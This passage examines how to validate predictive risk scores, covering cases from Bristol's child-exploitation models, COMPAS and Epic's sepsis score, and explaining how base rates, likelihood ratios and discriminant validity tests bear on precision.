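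In an application for a policing award, Insight Bristol (2019) described one of the team's scores, which estimated the risk of child sexual exploitation. The team trained the model on children who had a specialist worker from the charity Barnardo's, using their records from when the support began. This was sensible, because later records would have shown the children after the support had started to reduce their risk. The model used over 90 indicators, such as going missing, exclusion from school and domestic abuse. It also took account of risky associates, counting two people as associates if at least three recorded events linked them.

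The team's test of the model was much weaker, because it checked whether the model could identify the same children it had learned from. The model flagged 94% of them, and they made up 69% of everyone it flagged. The team treated the other 31% as children whose risk nobody had noticed. Some may have been, but a test that counts every apparent false alarm as a discovery can't show whether the model flags children wrongly.

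According to IICSA, the public inquiry into child sexual abuse, Bristol's own analysis in September 2020 rated the model "Very Strong" at finding exploited children and at avoiding false alarms. The inquiry contrasted this with research on predictive models for children in four other areas. Those models missed four in five children at risk, and six in ten of the children they flagged were not at risk.

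A score for criminal exploitation followed in 2019. According to Bristol City Council's *How your data is used in modelling*, the score is a sum of risk factors in police data, because there was no clearly defined group of exploited children to train a model on. Wilding and Burgess report that it also used rent arrears and free school meals, so the two accounts may describe different versions.

The police wanted to cover their whole force area, which includes five councils. By 2019, the team had retrained the sexual-exploitation model on a smaller set of indicators that Bristol shared with Somerset. Social Finance, a non-profit that reviewed the project for the two councils in 2023, reported that the force later tried to get data from the other councils, but the negotiations stalled. To treat all five areas alike, the force stopped using Bristol's council data and relied on its own records.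 These covered victims and perpetrators of crime but lacked most of the social information that the model had used.

Council staff then found that children they knew to be vulnerable were missing from the results. One wrote in an email that people who had been victims of sexual offences in the past month scored below people who had committed burglaries. That order is hard to defend in a score for sexual exploitation, even though a recent victim is not always the person most at risk of further abuse. One worker used to check all 30 names on a list but gradually stopped because it took so much time. Another would not mention the scores in meetings.

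These are staff impressions rather than measurements, but the change they describe is close to a natural reliability test because the children were the same and only the files behind their scores had changed. The team could easily have run a proper test before anyone used the new version, by scoring every child in Bristol with both versions and counting how many crossed the cut-off.

Nobody can easily test the models now. Social Finance tried but could not find the source code or the list of variables. *Surveillance isn't safeguarding* (The Bristol Cable, 2026) reports that staff had called both models "not fit for operational use" and that the council shut them down in May 2023. Neither the council nor the police appears to have kept a record of why.

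Gary Davies, who led Insight Bristol, says the project helped protect children by giving staff a fuller picture of families. Social Finance partly supports him. It found the database useful but called the risk scores its weakest element. Davies says the scores had little effect because staff neither understood nor valued them. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2019 award application, which said that risk scores "played a key role" in getting support to families, and that 243 cases had gone to key workers in 2017–18. Christine Townsend, who chairs the council's children's committee, said that analytics had never replaced professional judgement and that the council now uses prediction only to identify children likely to be out of education, employment or training after school.

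Those replies mainly concern children the scores wrongly flagged. In The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects*, a youth worker raised the opposite problem, that a child with "good" data could get no attention while meetings focused on high scorers. A professional can overrule a high score after meeting the family, but may never look at a child missing from the list.

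### Avon and Somerset's other models

The police force built many other models, including ones for burglary, missing people and domestic abuse. It gave the reporters more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models, covering 2017 to 2024. The auditing firm Eticas reviewed the scores and found that most of the models had low precision, meaning that the predicted event did not happen for most of the people they flagged. Precision for the burglary model was below 10% for more than three years.

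The force said it had never deployed the burglary model, and that an automated process had kept auditing it using a "static file" that nobody had deleted. If so, the model's errors affected nobody, and the force was right to reject it. It would also mean that the force produced audit figures for years without distinguishing models in use from those it had dropped.

Eticas also found that performance figures for several models shifted sharply, which it called untypical of well-governed models. Such a shift can come from a retrained model, a change in the data or a new way of calculating the figures. An evaluator can tell these causes apart only if the organisation has kept a dated record of each change.

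Avon and Somerset Police still uses its Offender Management App, which it designed to hold data on around 300,000 people. The force's *Predictive Data Science Models* (2025) gives the latest figures for the reoffending model behind the app. About 75.5% of the people the model flags reoffend, but it flags only 33.9% of those who reoffend. On these figures, the model could help officers choose a few people to concentrate on, but a low score would be poor evidence that someone will not reoffend.

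The force's figures are open to doubt. It also reports a Matthews coefficient, a kind of correlation between predictions and outcomes, of 0.71 for this model. The model's reported accuracy, precision and recall (the share of reoffenders it finds) together imply a coefficient of only about 0.50, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. The force reports that another of its models, for repeat violence by adults, finds 99.6% of reoffenders with a precision of 98.5%, whereas the best of the Catalan models were right only about 70% of the time. Results as good as the force's usually mean that information about the outcome has got into the inputs, or that analysts tested the model on its own training data.

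It is also unclear what the app's score is meant to measure. Avon and Somerset Police says on its *Data science* page that none of its tools assesses how likely a person is to commit a crime, but it describes the model in the 2025 figures as giving the "risk of reoffending". The force says it regularly monitors its models and updates them or turns them off if there are problems. It told Wilding and Burgess that it was looking for an independent party to review the models.

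### People born in different years

A model can also become less accurate without being changed. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, followed 1,057 people who had grown up in Chicago. They trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied those models to people born in the mid-1990s. One model used six classic risk factors, including sex, self-control and family poverty, and another started with 35 inputs.

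Both models worked well for the older group but greatly overestimated risk for the younger one. With the six-factor model, a predicted risk of 40% corresponded to an actual arrest rate of about 39% in the older group and 21% in the younger. Overall, the six-factor model's predictions for the younger group were about 89% too high, and the larger model's were 56% too high. The problem appeared in all three racial groups the researchers compared. Adding whether someone had been arrested at 17 or 18 reduced the overestimates for later arrests to about 67% and 35%.

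The ranking changed too, which matters to an agency deciding whom to help first. Overestimating everyone's risk by the same proportion would have left the ranking unchanged. Montana and colleagues ranked the younger group with models trained on each generation and compared the top quarters. On average, only 53% of the people in one top quarter were also in the other, and the rank correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.76. By comparison, when they ranked the older group with different methods and inputs, the top quarters overlapped by 65 to 98%.

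This comparison probably makes the effect of birth year look somewhat larger than it is. The models that agreed well were all trained on the same older people, while the models in the other comparison were trained on two separate, fairly small samples. Two samples from the same generation would also have produced some disagreement. Chance is less likely to explain why some individual risk factors changed. Having an immigrant parent or caregiver was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older group, but having a first-generation immigrant caregiver was associated with a higher risk in the younger group. Lowering everyone's score by the same amount would not correct for that change.

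The participants were a cross-section of Chicago's children, not defendants, and courts usually predict over a shorter period than seven or eight years. The researchers got similar results when they used arrests up to age 21 to predict arrests from 22 to 24, but they say the test still needs to be repeated on people already in the justice system. Robert Sampson, one of the four researchers, argues in *Marked by Time* (2026) that changes in policing, violence and even lead exposure undermine the belief in stable individual propensities to commit crime. On that view, a reoffending score describes a person in a particular period, and a judge should not read it as a lasting trait.

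### Telling a bad score from a changed world

If a score changes when neither the people nor their circumstances have changed, that is evidence against the score. If a child's score drops because one agency stopped sharing files, at least one of the two scores was a poor measure of that child's risk. The same is true when two equally accurate models disagree about someone, although a small disagreement near the cut-off may only mean that the data are too limited to estimate that person's risk precisely.

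A change over several years is harder to interpret. Suppose ambulance call-outs for falls in the town drop by a third, and the old handrail model now overestimates them. The council may have started gritting icy pavements, so fewer people fall. In that case the model was right when the analysts built it and now needs new data. Or the ambulance service may have stopped sending crews to minor falls. Then people fall as often as before, and the drop shows that the model was always partly predicting ambulance policy. Hospital records of hip fractures would help distinguish the two explanations.

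Both behaviour and police enforcement seem to have changed in Chicago. Montana and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same data, which found that the two changes contributed about equally to the differences in arrests between generations. Retraining the model on recent arrests would correct its arrest forecasts for both. But about half of that correction would reflect changes in policing, so the new model would be no safer to read as a measure of offending.

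Montana and colleagues recommend updating models frequently and giving recent cases more weight in training. Agencies can be very slow to update. New York City used the same score to predict missed court appearances from 2003 to 2020. But every update moves some people across the cut-off, and a model retrained on a small batch of recent cases may move many by chance. An agency can monitor this by keeping a fixed set of past cases, scoring them with the old and new versions before each change, and publishing how many people cross the cut-off. This requires keeping the old version's code, which Bristol apparently did not do.

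## Testing whether the score tracks something else

A score can stay the same from one version of a model to the next and still measure something other than its construct. With the town's handrail score, for example, every pendant wearer scores higher than every non-wearer, so the score's AUC for identifying wearers is 1. This makes the problem obvious, but an evaluator would calculate that AUC only after suspecting that the score might track pendant wearing.

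Discriminant validity is evidence that a score does not mainly measure something other than what it is meant to measure. To test it, an evaluator first lists rival explanations of what the score measures, which they can find by looking at the most heavily weighted inputs, the people who create the records, and critics' complaints. For each rival explanation, the evaluator finds a recorded fact that represents it, then checks whether the score predicts that fact as well as it predicts the intended outcome.

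Some correlation with a rival variable, such as age, is normal. Older residents usually fall more, so a good fall-risk score should be higher for them. The evaluator has to determine whether the score shows only this expected correlation or mostly tracks age.

### A statistical test for rival explanations

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a formal test. It calls outcomes that could reasonably stand in for the construct "permissible" and rival outcomes "impermissible". An outcome may be impermissible for ethical reasons, as with race, or because it is a different condition. For example, a tool for diagnosing depression should not mainly detect chronic pain, which often accompanies depression but may need different treatment. These labels apply only to what the score predicts, so a model could still use an impermissible outcome, such as age,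 as an input.

With one permissible outcome, the test works as follows:

1. Set aside some of the records and use them to convert the score s into a probability, separately for each outcome. The formula is p = 1 / (1 + e^(As + B)), with different values of A and B for the two outcomes.
2. For everyone else, calculate a loss for each outcome, which measures how far the probability was from what happened. With log loss, a prediction of 70% costs 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not.
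3. For each person, subtract one loss from the other: Δ = L(impermissible) − L(permissible). A positive Δ means that the score predicted the permissible outcome better.
4. Test the null hypothesis E[Δ] ≤ 0 against the alternative E[Δ] > 0. Coston uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones.

The first step, Platt scaling, is necessary because a score may be on the wrong scale for one or both outcomes. For example, a COMPAS decile of 8 is not a probability of rearrest or of being young.

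With several permissible outcomes, the evaluator ranks all the losses for each person and tests whether the impermissible outcome tends to have the highest loss. An evaluator who tests several models or rivals also needs a stricter threshold, because each extra test is another chance to pass by luck.

The null hypothesis is that the score predicts the rival outcome at least as well as the intended one. If that is true, the score has at most a 5% chance of passing at the usual threshold, so a pass is good evidence that the score predicts the intended outcome better. A failure is inconclusive, because the score may follow the rival outcome or the sample may be too small to show that it doesn't. Coston recommends collecting more data first. If the score still fails, its developers should reconsider the outcome they trained it on, and whether to predict at all, before they train another model.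 Adjusting a model repeatedly until it passes would make the result meaningless.

### Law school applicants and the problem of rare outcomes

Coston first applied the test to data on American law school applicants. A simple model used entrance test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed when gender was the rival but failed when race was, because its output predicted race better than any of the three permissible outcomes for 91% of the people tested. A second model, which Coston trained to hide race, also failed.

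These results need careful interpretation because 93% of the people in the data were white. Coston calibrates each outcome separately to keep differences in how common the outcomes are from distorting the comparison, but this only partly works. After calibration, a random score would give everyone a 50% chance of an outcome that half of them have, for an average log loss of 0.69, and an 8% chance of an outcome that 8% of them have, for an average log loss of 0.28. It would appear to predict the rarer outcome much better, although it contains no information about either. The same happens with very common outcomes, such as one that 93% of people have.

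One of Coston's additional checks seems to show this. The rival was high family income, which about 8% of applicants had. The model's AUC was only 0.54 for income, compared with 0.65 for overall grades, yet it failed the test. For 92% of applicants, about the share without a high income, its loss was lower for income than for grades.

This problem does not affect the simple model's result for race, because AUC does not depend on how common an outcome is. The model's AUC was 0.89 for race and between 0.63 and 0.76 for the three permissible outcomes. An evaluator could make the test fairer by measuring how much the score reduces the loss for each outcome compared with predicting the average rate for everyone.

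### COMPAS and young defendants

Coston next used the Broward County data to test whether COMPAS does more than identify young defendants. Coston treated rearrest within two years as the outcome the score may permissibly track, and being under 25 and being Black as the attributes it might track instead.

| Outcome | AUC of the COMPAS decile | Correlation with the decile | p-value against rearrest |
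|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest within two years | 0.702 | 0.36 | – |
| Being under 25 | 0.690 | 0.24 | about 1 |
| Being Black | 0.679 | 0.31 | 0.0255 |

Because Coston tested two rivals, the smaller p-value had to be no higher than 0.025. That p-value, for race, was about 0.0005 too high, so COMPAS failed on both. If Coston had tested only race, the same p-value would have counted as a pass, so the result is weak evidence.

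Far fewer defendants were under 25 than had a rearrest, which biased the comparison of losses towards age. The AUCs are therefore a better guide than the p-value for age, even though the p-value looks decisive. By AUC, COMPAS separates defendants under 25 from older ones almost as well as it separates people who were later rearrested from people who weren't. This doesn't prove that the score measures only youth, since police do arrest young people more often. A more direct check would be whether, among defendants of the same age, those with higher scores have more rearrests.

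Coston concludes only that the data did not establish discriminant validity against either rival construct, which casts doubt on whether COMPAS measures anything beyond youth. A new model trained on the same data to predict rearrest also failed the test for age, so the problem is not specific to COMPAS.

Passing the test would not have done much to establish the score's validity either. Even if a score predicts rearrest better than it predicts age, rearrest may be a poor measure of crime, and Coston uses it only to illustrate the method. The data also exclude defendants who were kept in custody, although courts use such scores to assess all defendants, including those they later detain.

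### How much of COMPAS age and prior record can reproduce

Another approach is to measure how much of a score can be reproduced from the rival factor. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) did this for the violence scores of 4,020 Broward County defendants. Stevenson and Slobogin could not see the scoring formula, so they used regression to measure how much of the variation in scores each set of facts explained.

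| Facts used | Share of variation in the violence score explained |
|---|---|
| Gender and race | 10% |
| Current charge and criminal history | about 20% |
| Age | 57% |
| Age and number of prior arrests | 68% |
| All of these facts | 72% |

Adding age to a model that already included every other factor explained another 48% of the variation, and no other factor added more than 5%. Age mattered less for the general risk score, where it explained 27% by itself. Some of the apparent effect of age may come from inputs that the researchers could not observe, such as employment, which varies with age.

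The developer discloses that two of the violence score's five inputs are the person's age at the assessment and their age at first adjudication. Using age is reasonable in a forecast of arrests, because younger people are more likely to be arrested.

Stevenson and Slobogin point out that a judge may take "high risk of violence" to mean that a defendant has a bad character or a history of violent acts, when the main reason for the label may be that the defendant is 19. American courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency because young people are less responsible for their actions. A judge who does not know how much of the score comes from age could instead give a defendant a longer sentence for being young. Stevenson and Slobogin recommend telling judges which factors most influenced the score.

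*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) lists people in Broward County who had low COMPAS violence scores despite significant criminal histories. These low scores could result from a formula that depends heavily on age or from data entry errors, and an outsider cannot tell which without seeing the calculation.

Other research has compared accuracy rather than the scores themselves. Stevenson and Slobogin describe a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid, who reported that people recruited online predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS from only seven facts about each defendant. According to Coston, that study and work by Rudin found that simple models using only age and prior offences perform about as well as more complex ones.

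Equal accuracy is weaker evidence of what COMPAS measures than the regression results are, because two equally accurate models can flag different people. But it matters to a court deciding whether to buy COMPAS. If a short formula predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS, the vendor needs to show some other advantage.

### The claim to measure criminal needs

Northpointe, now called equivant, replied to Dressel and Farid in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. It objected that they had no independent sample for validation and had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. It said most of the 137 items are needs factors that are not used in the risk score.

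The correction about inputs makes the finding about accuracy less surprising but does not refute it. A risk score with only a few inputs could easily resemble a formula with two. The correction also means that most of what an interviewer asks a defendant has no effect on the risk score.

The claim that COMPAS measures criminal needs therefore depends on its separate needs scales, which none of these studies tested. Neither the risk score's accuracy nor the influence of age on it is evidence about whether those scales measure needs.

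An evaluator could test whether each needs scale measures the need it is meant to measure or something else. A scale for drug problems, for example, should correlate more strongly with failed drug tests than with age or the number of past arrests. It should also agree more closely with a separate clinical assessment of drug use than with the COMPAS scale for housing problems. The second comparison, which follows Campbell and Fiske's method, is useful because scales from one interview may agree only because the same interviewer filled them in. If the drug scale failed both checks, a probation officer would have little reason to use it to choose a treatment.

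### Epic's sepsis score and doctors' suspicions

In hospitals, a score can also reflect what staff already believe. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic medical records, released a score in 2018 meant to warn staff before sepsis develops. The first version recalculates each patient's risk every 20 minutes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

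The sepsis score's inputs included antibiotics. Doctors often order antibiotics, blood cultures or a test for lactate (a substance that builds up in severe illness) because they already suspect sepsis. The score may therefore rise because a doctor is worried, in which case it could predict sepsis accurately without giving the doctor any new information.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) independently tested Epic's sepsis score on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. At the alert threshold, the score flagged 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

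*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that Epic disputed the study. Much of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used an imprecise definition of sepsis based on billing codes. Healthcare Innovation also reported his criticism that Epic had developed the score to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. A model trained that way learns to predict when clinicians act and has little chance to learn about the cases they miss.

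### Scoring patients before treatment began

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the rival explanation by taking each patient's highest score up to a cutoff time and then moving the cutoff earlier. The study used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

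| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first figure is high, but it doesn't show whether the score can give an early warning, because it includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. The last figure is no better than chance. Performance fell most, to 0.53, when the researchers excluded scores from after a blood culture order, and least, to 0.61, when they excluded scores from after an order for fluids. This fits the rival explanation, since doctors order blood cultures when they strongly suspect an infection.

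The fall may also have other causes. Any model would probably do worse early in a stay, when there is less information about the patient. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell by 0.15. More than half of Epic's drop might have occurred even without a link to doctors' orders.

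Using each patient's highest score may also have lowered the figures. Patients with neither sepsis nor any of these orders had their whole stay to reach a high score, while patients with sepsis often had only a few hours. The study is strong evidence that the first version gave doctors at this hospital little warning before they acted, but weaker evidence about how much of the score came from their suspicions.

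Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, told reporters that the data behind the score probably encode doctors' suspicions, perhaps unintentionally. Epic replied in a statement to Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and found benefits for patients. One hospital study reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after alerts began. But it compared different periods and identified sepsis from billing codes, so staff may have recorded more mild cases once they were looking for them. Results have also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version's AUC.

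### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, including Michigan. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture reduced this only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The score's correct flags typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff showed signs of recognising sepsis.

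This is a large improvement, and it is hard to explain if the new score merely reflects what doctors have ordered. The first version performed worse at all four systems, but in August 2025 Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used it, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. Staff could not see the scores, so the scores could not influence their decisions. Under the definition of sepsis that the model was trained on, the AUC was 0.89, and it did not fall when the researchers excluded scores generated after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics.

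Dutta and colleagues conclude that excluding scores recorded after doctors recognised sepsis did not significantly reduce performance. But in one of their tests, which excluded scores recorded after the first lactate order, the AUC fell sharply to 0.75. This drop is hard to interpret because the exclusion may also have changed which patients were compared. Another accuracy measure, which tends to rise when sepsis is more common among the patients tested, increased from 0.24 to 0.38. An evaluator would need to calculate the AUC with and without the later scores for the same patients to find out whether the score depends on lactate orders.

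Doctors' suspicions also affect the outcome. Both studies used the Sepsis-3 definition, which counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated would count as not having it. Excluding scores recorded after the first order prevents that order from affecting the prediction, but a doctor's later decision still helps determine whether the prediction counts as correct.

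The recorded time of onset can be late as well. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians using descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. They may have been quicker to suspect sepsis in a survey than they would be on a busy ward. Still, an alert that comes five hours before the recorded onset may be too late to change what a doctor does.

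A better test would use an outcome that does not depend on the original doctors' decisions. Independent physicians could review a random sample of records, including those of patients who never received antibiotics, and judge who had sepsis and when it began. If the second version gave high scores to patients whose sepsis the staff had missed, that would be much stronger evidence that it measures the illness rather than doctors' suspicion of it.

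## Reading accuracy figures correctly

At the University of Michigan's hospital, only 12% of the patients flagged by Epic's first sepsis score had sepsis. The score was weak, but sepsis was also uncommon, occurring in 7% of stays, and even a good score produces many false alarms when the event is rare. A court that reads "high risk of violence" on a report faces the same problem, and the predicted violence is usually even rarer than sepsis was.

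### Why a good AUC is not enough

*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 studies of these tools. Most of the studies reported an AUC but no false positive rate, and only two checked calibration. In the 16 independent studies with more than 500 people, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

An AUC measures how well a score ranks people against one another, but a judge deciding a single case needs to know how often people labelled high risk go on to offend. That figure is the positive predictive value, or precision.

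Suppose a court scores 1,000 defendants, and police would arrest 30 of them (3%) for a violent offence if the court released everyone. The score flags 40% of those 30 and 10% of the other 970. That makes 12 correct flags and 97 false ones, so a flag is right 11% of the time. In a second court, the score flags the same percentages of each group, but police would arrest 250 of the 1,000 defendants (25%) for a violent offence. That makes 100 correct flags and 75 false ones, so a flag is right 57% of the time. The AUC of the flag is 0.65 in both courts.

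The likelihood ratio (LR) is how many times more often the score flags people who will have the event than people who will not. Here it is 40% divided by 10%, or 4. If s is the share flagged among people who will have the event, q the share flagged among everyone else, and π the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

precision = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

Dividing top and bottom by q(1 − π) leaves only the likelihood ratio and the base rate. The result is easiest to use in odds:

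odds after a flag = LR × π / (1 − π)

In the first court, the odds before a flag are 3 to 97. A flag multiplies them by 4, giving odds of 12 to 97, which is a probability of 12 out of 109, or 11%.

The flag is still informative. In the first court, 11% of flagged defendants would be arrested for a violent crime, more than five times the 2% rate among unflagged defendants. But a judge who hears "high risk" may not picture someone with an 89% chance of no such arrest. Low precision, such as the under 10% for Avon and Somerset's burglary model, can likewise result as much from the rarity of the event as from a poor model.

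### The ratio a tool would need

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, uses this arithmetic to set a limit on predictions of violence before trial. In most American jurisdictions, 2 to 5% of released defendants face arrest for a violent felony during that period. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest likelihood ratio that achieves a precision of α:

LR ≥ α / (1 − α) × (1 − π) / π

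| Base rate | Precision with a ratio of 4 | Ratio needed for 50% precision | Ratio needed for 75% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 57% | 3 | 9 |
| 10% | 31% | 9 | 27 |
| 5% | 17% | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 11% | 32 | 97 |
| 1% | 4% | 99 | 297 |

The bound holds for any method of prediction, including a judge's intuition. Whether real tools fall short of it is an empirical question, and Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve ratios of about 2 to 6. The paper's direct evidence comes from the COMPAS violence scores of 4,743 people in Broward County. The score flagged 39.6% of those with a new violent arrest and 9.2% of the rest, a ratio of 4.3 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 5.8). Of the people flagged, 47% had a new violent arrest. This share was so high because the data defined violence broadly, which gave a base rate of 17.3%. At a base rate of 3%, the same ratio would reduce the share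 to 12%. For other tools, Pollanen relies on published AUCs, which do not determine the ratio at any particular cut-off.

That matters because a tool has a different ratio at each cut-off. For example, Heller and colleagues' model ranked people in Chicago by how likely they were to be shot, and the published figures imply a ratio of about 23 for the top 500, far above 6. Most of those 500 were still not shot, because fewer than 1% of everyone with a score was. The 500 also included only 2% of the city's victims. A very strict cut-off can therefore raise the ratio but exclude almost everyone the score is meant to identify. Pollanen makes the same point about the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points score that many American courts use before trial.

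Rescaling the scores cannot make a tool better at separating higher-risk people from lower-risk people. Suppose an analyst converts the scores with a formula f that always gives a higher score a higher converted value. A score is above the old cut-off t exactly when the converted score is above f(t), so a court that uses f(t) as its new cut-off flags the same people, and the likelihood ratio stays the same. Rescaling is still worthwhile if it replaces the label "high risk" with an accurate probability, such as 11%. To separate people better, the developer needs new information or a better way of combining the information the tool already uses.

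### Heavier policing and precision

Pollanen also shows how heavier policing can lower the precision that a score is able to reach. The argument concerns a score that counts yes-or-no markers, such as past arrests and pending charges, and flags anyone who has enough of them. It compares two groups under these assumptions:

- The groups have the same base rate of violence.
- Among people who will be violent, each marker is equally common in both groups.
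- Among people who will not, each marker is more common in the more heavily policed group.
- Once the group and the outcome are known, having one marker does not make another more likely.

More of the harmless people in the heavily policed group then reach the cut-off, which lowers the likelihood ratio and therefore the precision. Pollanen gives an example with ten markers, relaxing the last assumption so that the markers are moderately correlated. Each marker appears on the records of 15% of harmless people in the less policed group and 35% in the heavily policed group. The false positive rate is 1.1% in the first group and 14.8% in the second. At a base rate of 3%, precision is 64% in the first group and 11% in the second.

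The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The ratio in the lightly policed group is 57, and no tool in use is known to come close to that. The second assumption is also doubtful, because police who record more about harmless people probably record more about violent ones too. When Pollanen makes the markers somewhat more common among violent people in the heavily policed group, the gap in precision narrows from about six-fold to five-fold. A larger increase could narrow it further.

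The Broward data fit the theory only loosely. Black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants and 2.9 times the false positive rate. But a higher false positive rate does not by itself mean lower precision, because precision also depends on the base rate and on how many violent people the score flags.

### Whether a flag should be right half the time

Pollanen chose 50% because it matches a familiar legal standard, "more likely than not", and does not propose it as a rule for every decision. It may be too low for detention. Federal bail law requires "clear and convincing evidence" that a defendant is dangerous, and federal judges in a survey Pollanen cites put that standard at about 75% on average.

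The legal comparison is imperfect, however, because a standard of proof sets how sure a judge must be that a defendant is dangerous, not how likely a dangerous defendant is to offend. A judge could be almost certain that someone has an 11% chance of committing a violent offence. Pollanen notes that American law has not settled whether an 11% chance counts as dangerous.

Another way to set the standard is to weigh the two kinds of mistake. Let c be the harm of acting against someone who would not have offended, and m the harm of failing to act on someone who would. Acting does more good than harm if the person's risk p satisfies:

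p > c / (c + m)

The threshold for acting on a flag is 50% only when acting needlessly is as bad as failing to act. If missing a violent attack is ten times as bad as offering a victim protection she does not need, the threshold is 1/11, or 9%, so a flag that is right 11% of the time is accurate enough to justify offering protection. Jailing someone who would have done nothing is a much more serious mistake than offering unneeded protection, so detention requires a higher threshold. If a court detained people on a flag that was right 11% of the time, it would detain nine people to prevent one violent offence, even if detention always worked. Pollanen calls this figure the "number needed to detain" and wants courts to print it on risk reports.

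### What reviews of reoffending tools find

*The key role of base rates* (Weber, Schnyder and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence on error rates for four widely used tools, while Pollanen provides it only for COMPAS. Weber and colleagues pooled results for the four tools, then calculated each tool's precision at the lowest and highest recent reoffending rates they could find. The likelihood ratios in the table are their pooled rates of correct flags divided by their pooled rates of false flags.

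| Tool | Outcome | Likelihood ratio | Precision at the lowest base rate | Precision at the highest base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSI-R | Any offence | 1.5 | 36% (base rate 27%) | 63% (base rate 53%) |
| VRAG | Violence | 2.0 | 23% (13%) | 35% (21%) |
| ODARA | Partner violence | 2.1 | 24% (13%) | 64% (46%) |
| Static-99R | Sexual offence | 3.4 | 6% (2%) | 33% (13%) |

The tools' median AUCs are nearly the same, at 0.68 to 0.71. Static-99R has the best likelihood ratio, but at a base rate of 2% only about one in 16 of its flags is correct. Most LSI-R flags are correct in groups where more than half of offenders are reconvicted, even though LSI-R has the worst ratio. These ratios support the lower part of Pollanen's range, but each comes from only five to seven samples, and the estimates for Static-99R are especially uncertain.

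Weber and colleagues suggest using the tools mainly to identify people at low risk, since few people with low scores reoffend. This is less impressive when few people reoffend overall. When 2% of people commit a new sexual offence, 98% do not, compared with 98.7% of those rated low risk on Static-99R. The difference is larger for the VRAG, where about 92% of people rated low risk commit no new violent offence, compared with 87% overall.

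Base rates also change. In the group used to develop the VRAG, 31% reoffended violently, compared with 13 to 21% in recent Austrian and German statistics, so a table of expected rates from the original group would exaggerate the risk today. The two studies in Fazel and colleagues' review that checked calibration both examined Static-99. The tool predicted 1.9 times as many offences as occurred in one study and 1.3 times as many in the other, though the second excess could have been due to chance.

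For this reason, Weber and colleagues recommend relying mainly on a person's rank among other offenders. But a rank, like a COMPAS decile, does not show how likely the person is to reoffend, so a judge would still need the recent local reoffending rate for people with similar scores.

The studies behind these reviews have other faults. Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 large independent studies as having a high risk of bias. Ten of the 16 had outcome data only for people who stayed in the same state or region, so someone who moved away and reoffended would count as not having reoffended. Small studies, and studies in which a tool's developers took part, tended to report higher AUCs.

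Tools used by the police perform no better. *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage* (Ryland, Burghart and colleagues, 2025) covered 28 of them and found that prediction was weakest for partner violence, with a pooled AUC of 0.64.

A tool with an ordinary AUC can still be useful when the event is common. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested OxRec on 1,770 people, 43% of whom reoffended within two years. OxRec's AUC was 0.71, about the same as the other tools. At that base rate, a likelihood ratio just above 1.3 is enough for a flag to be right more often than wrong.

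### Outcomes that nobody sees

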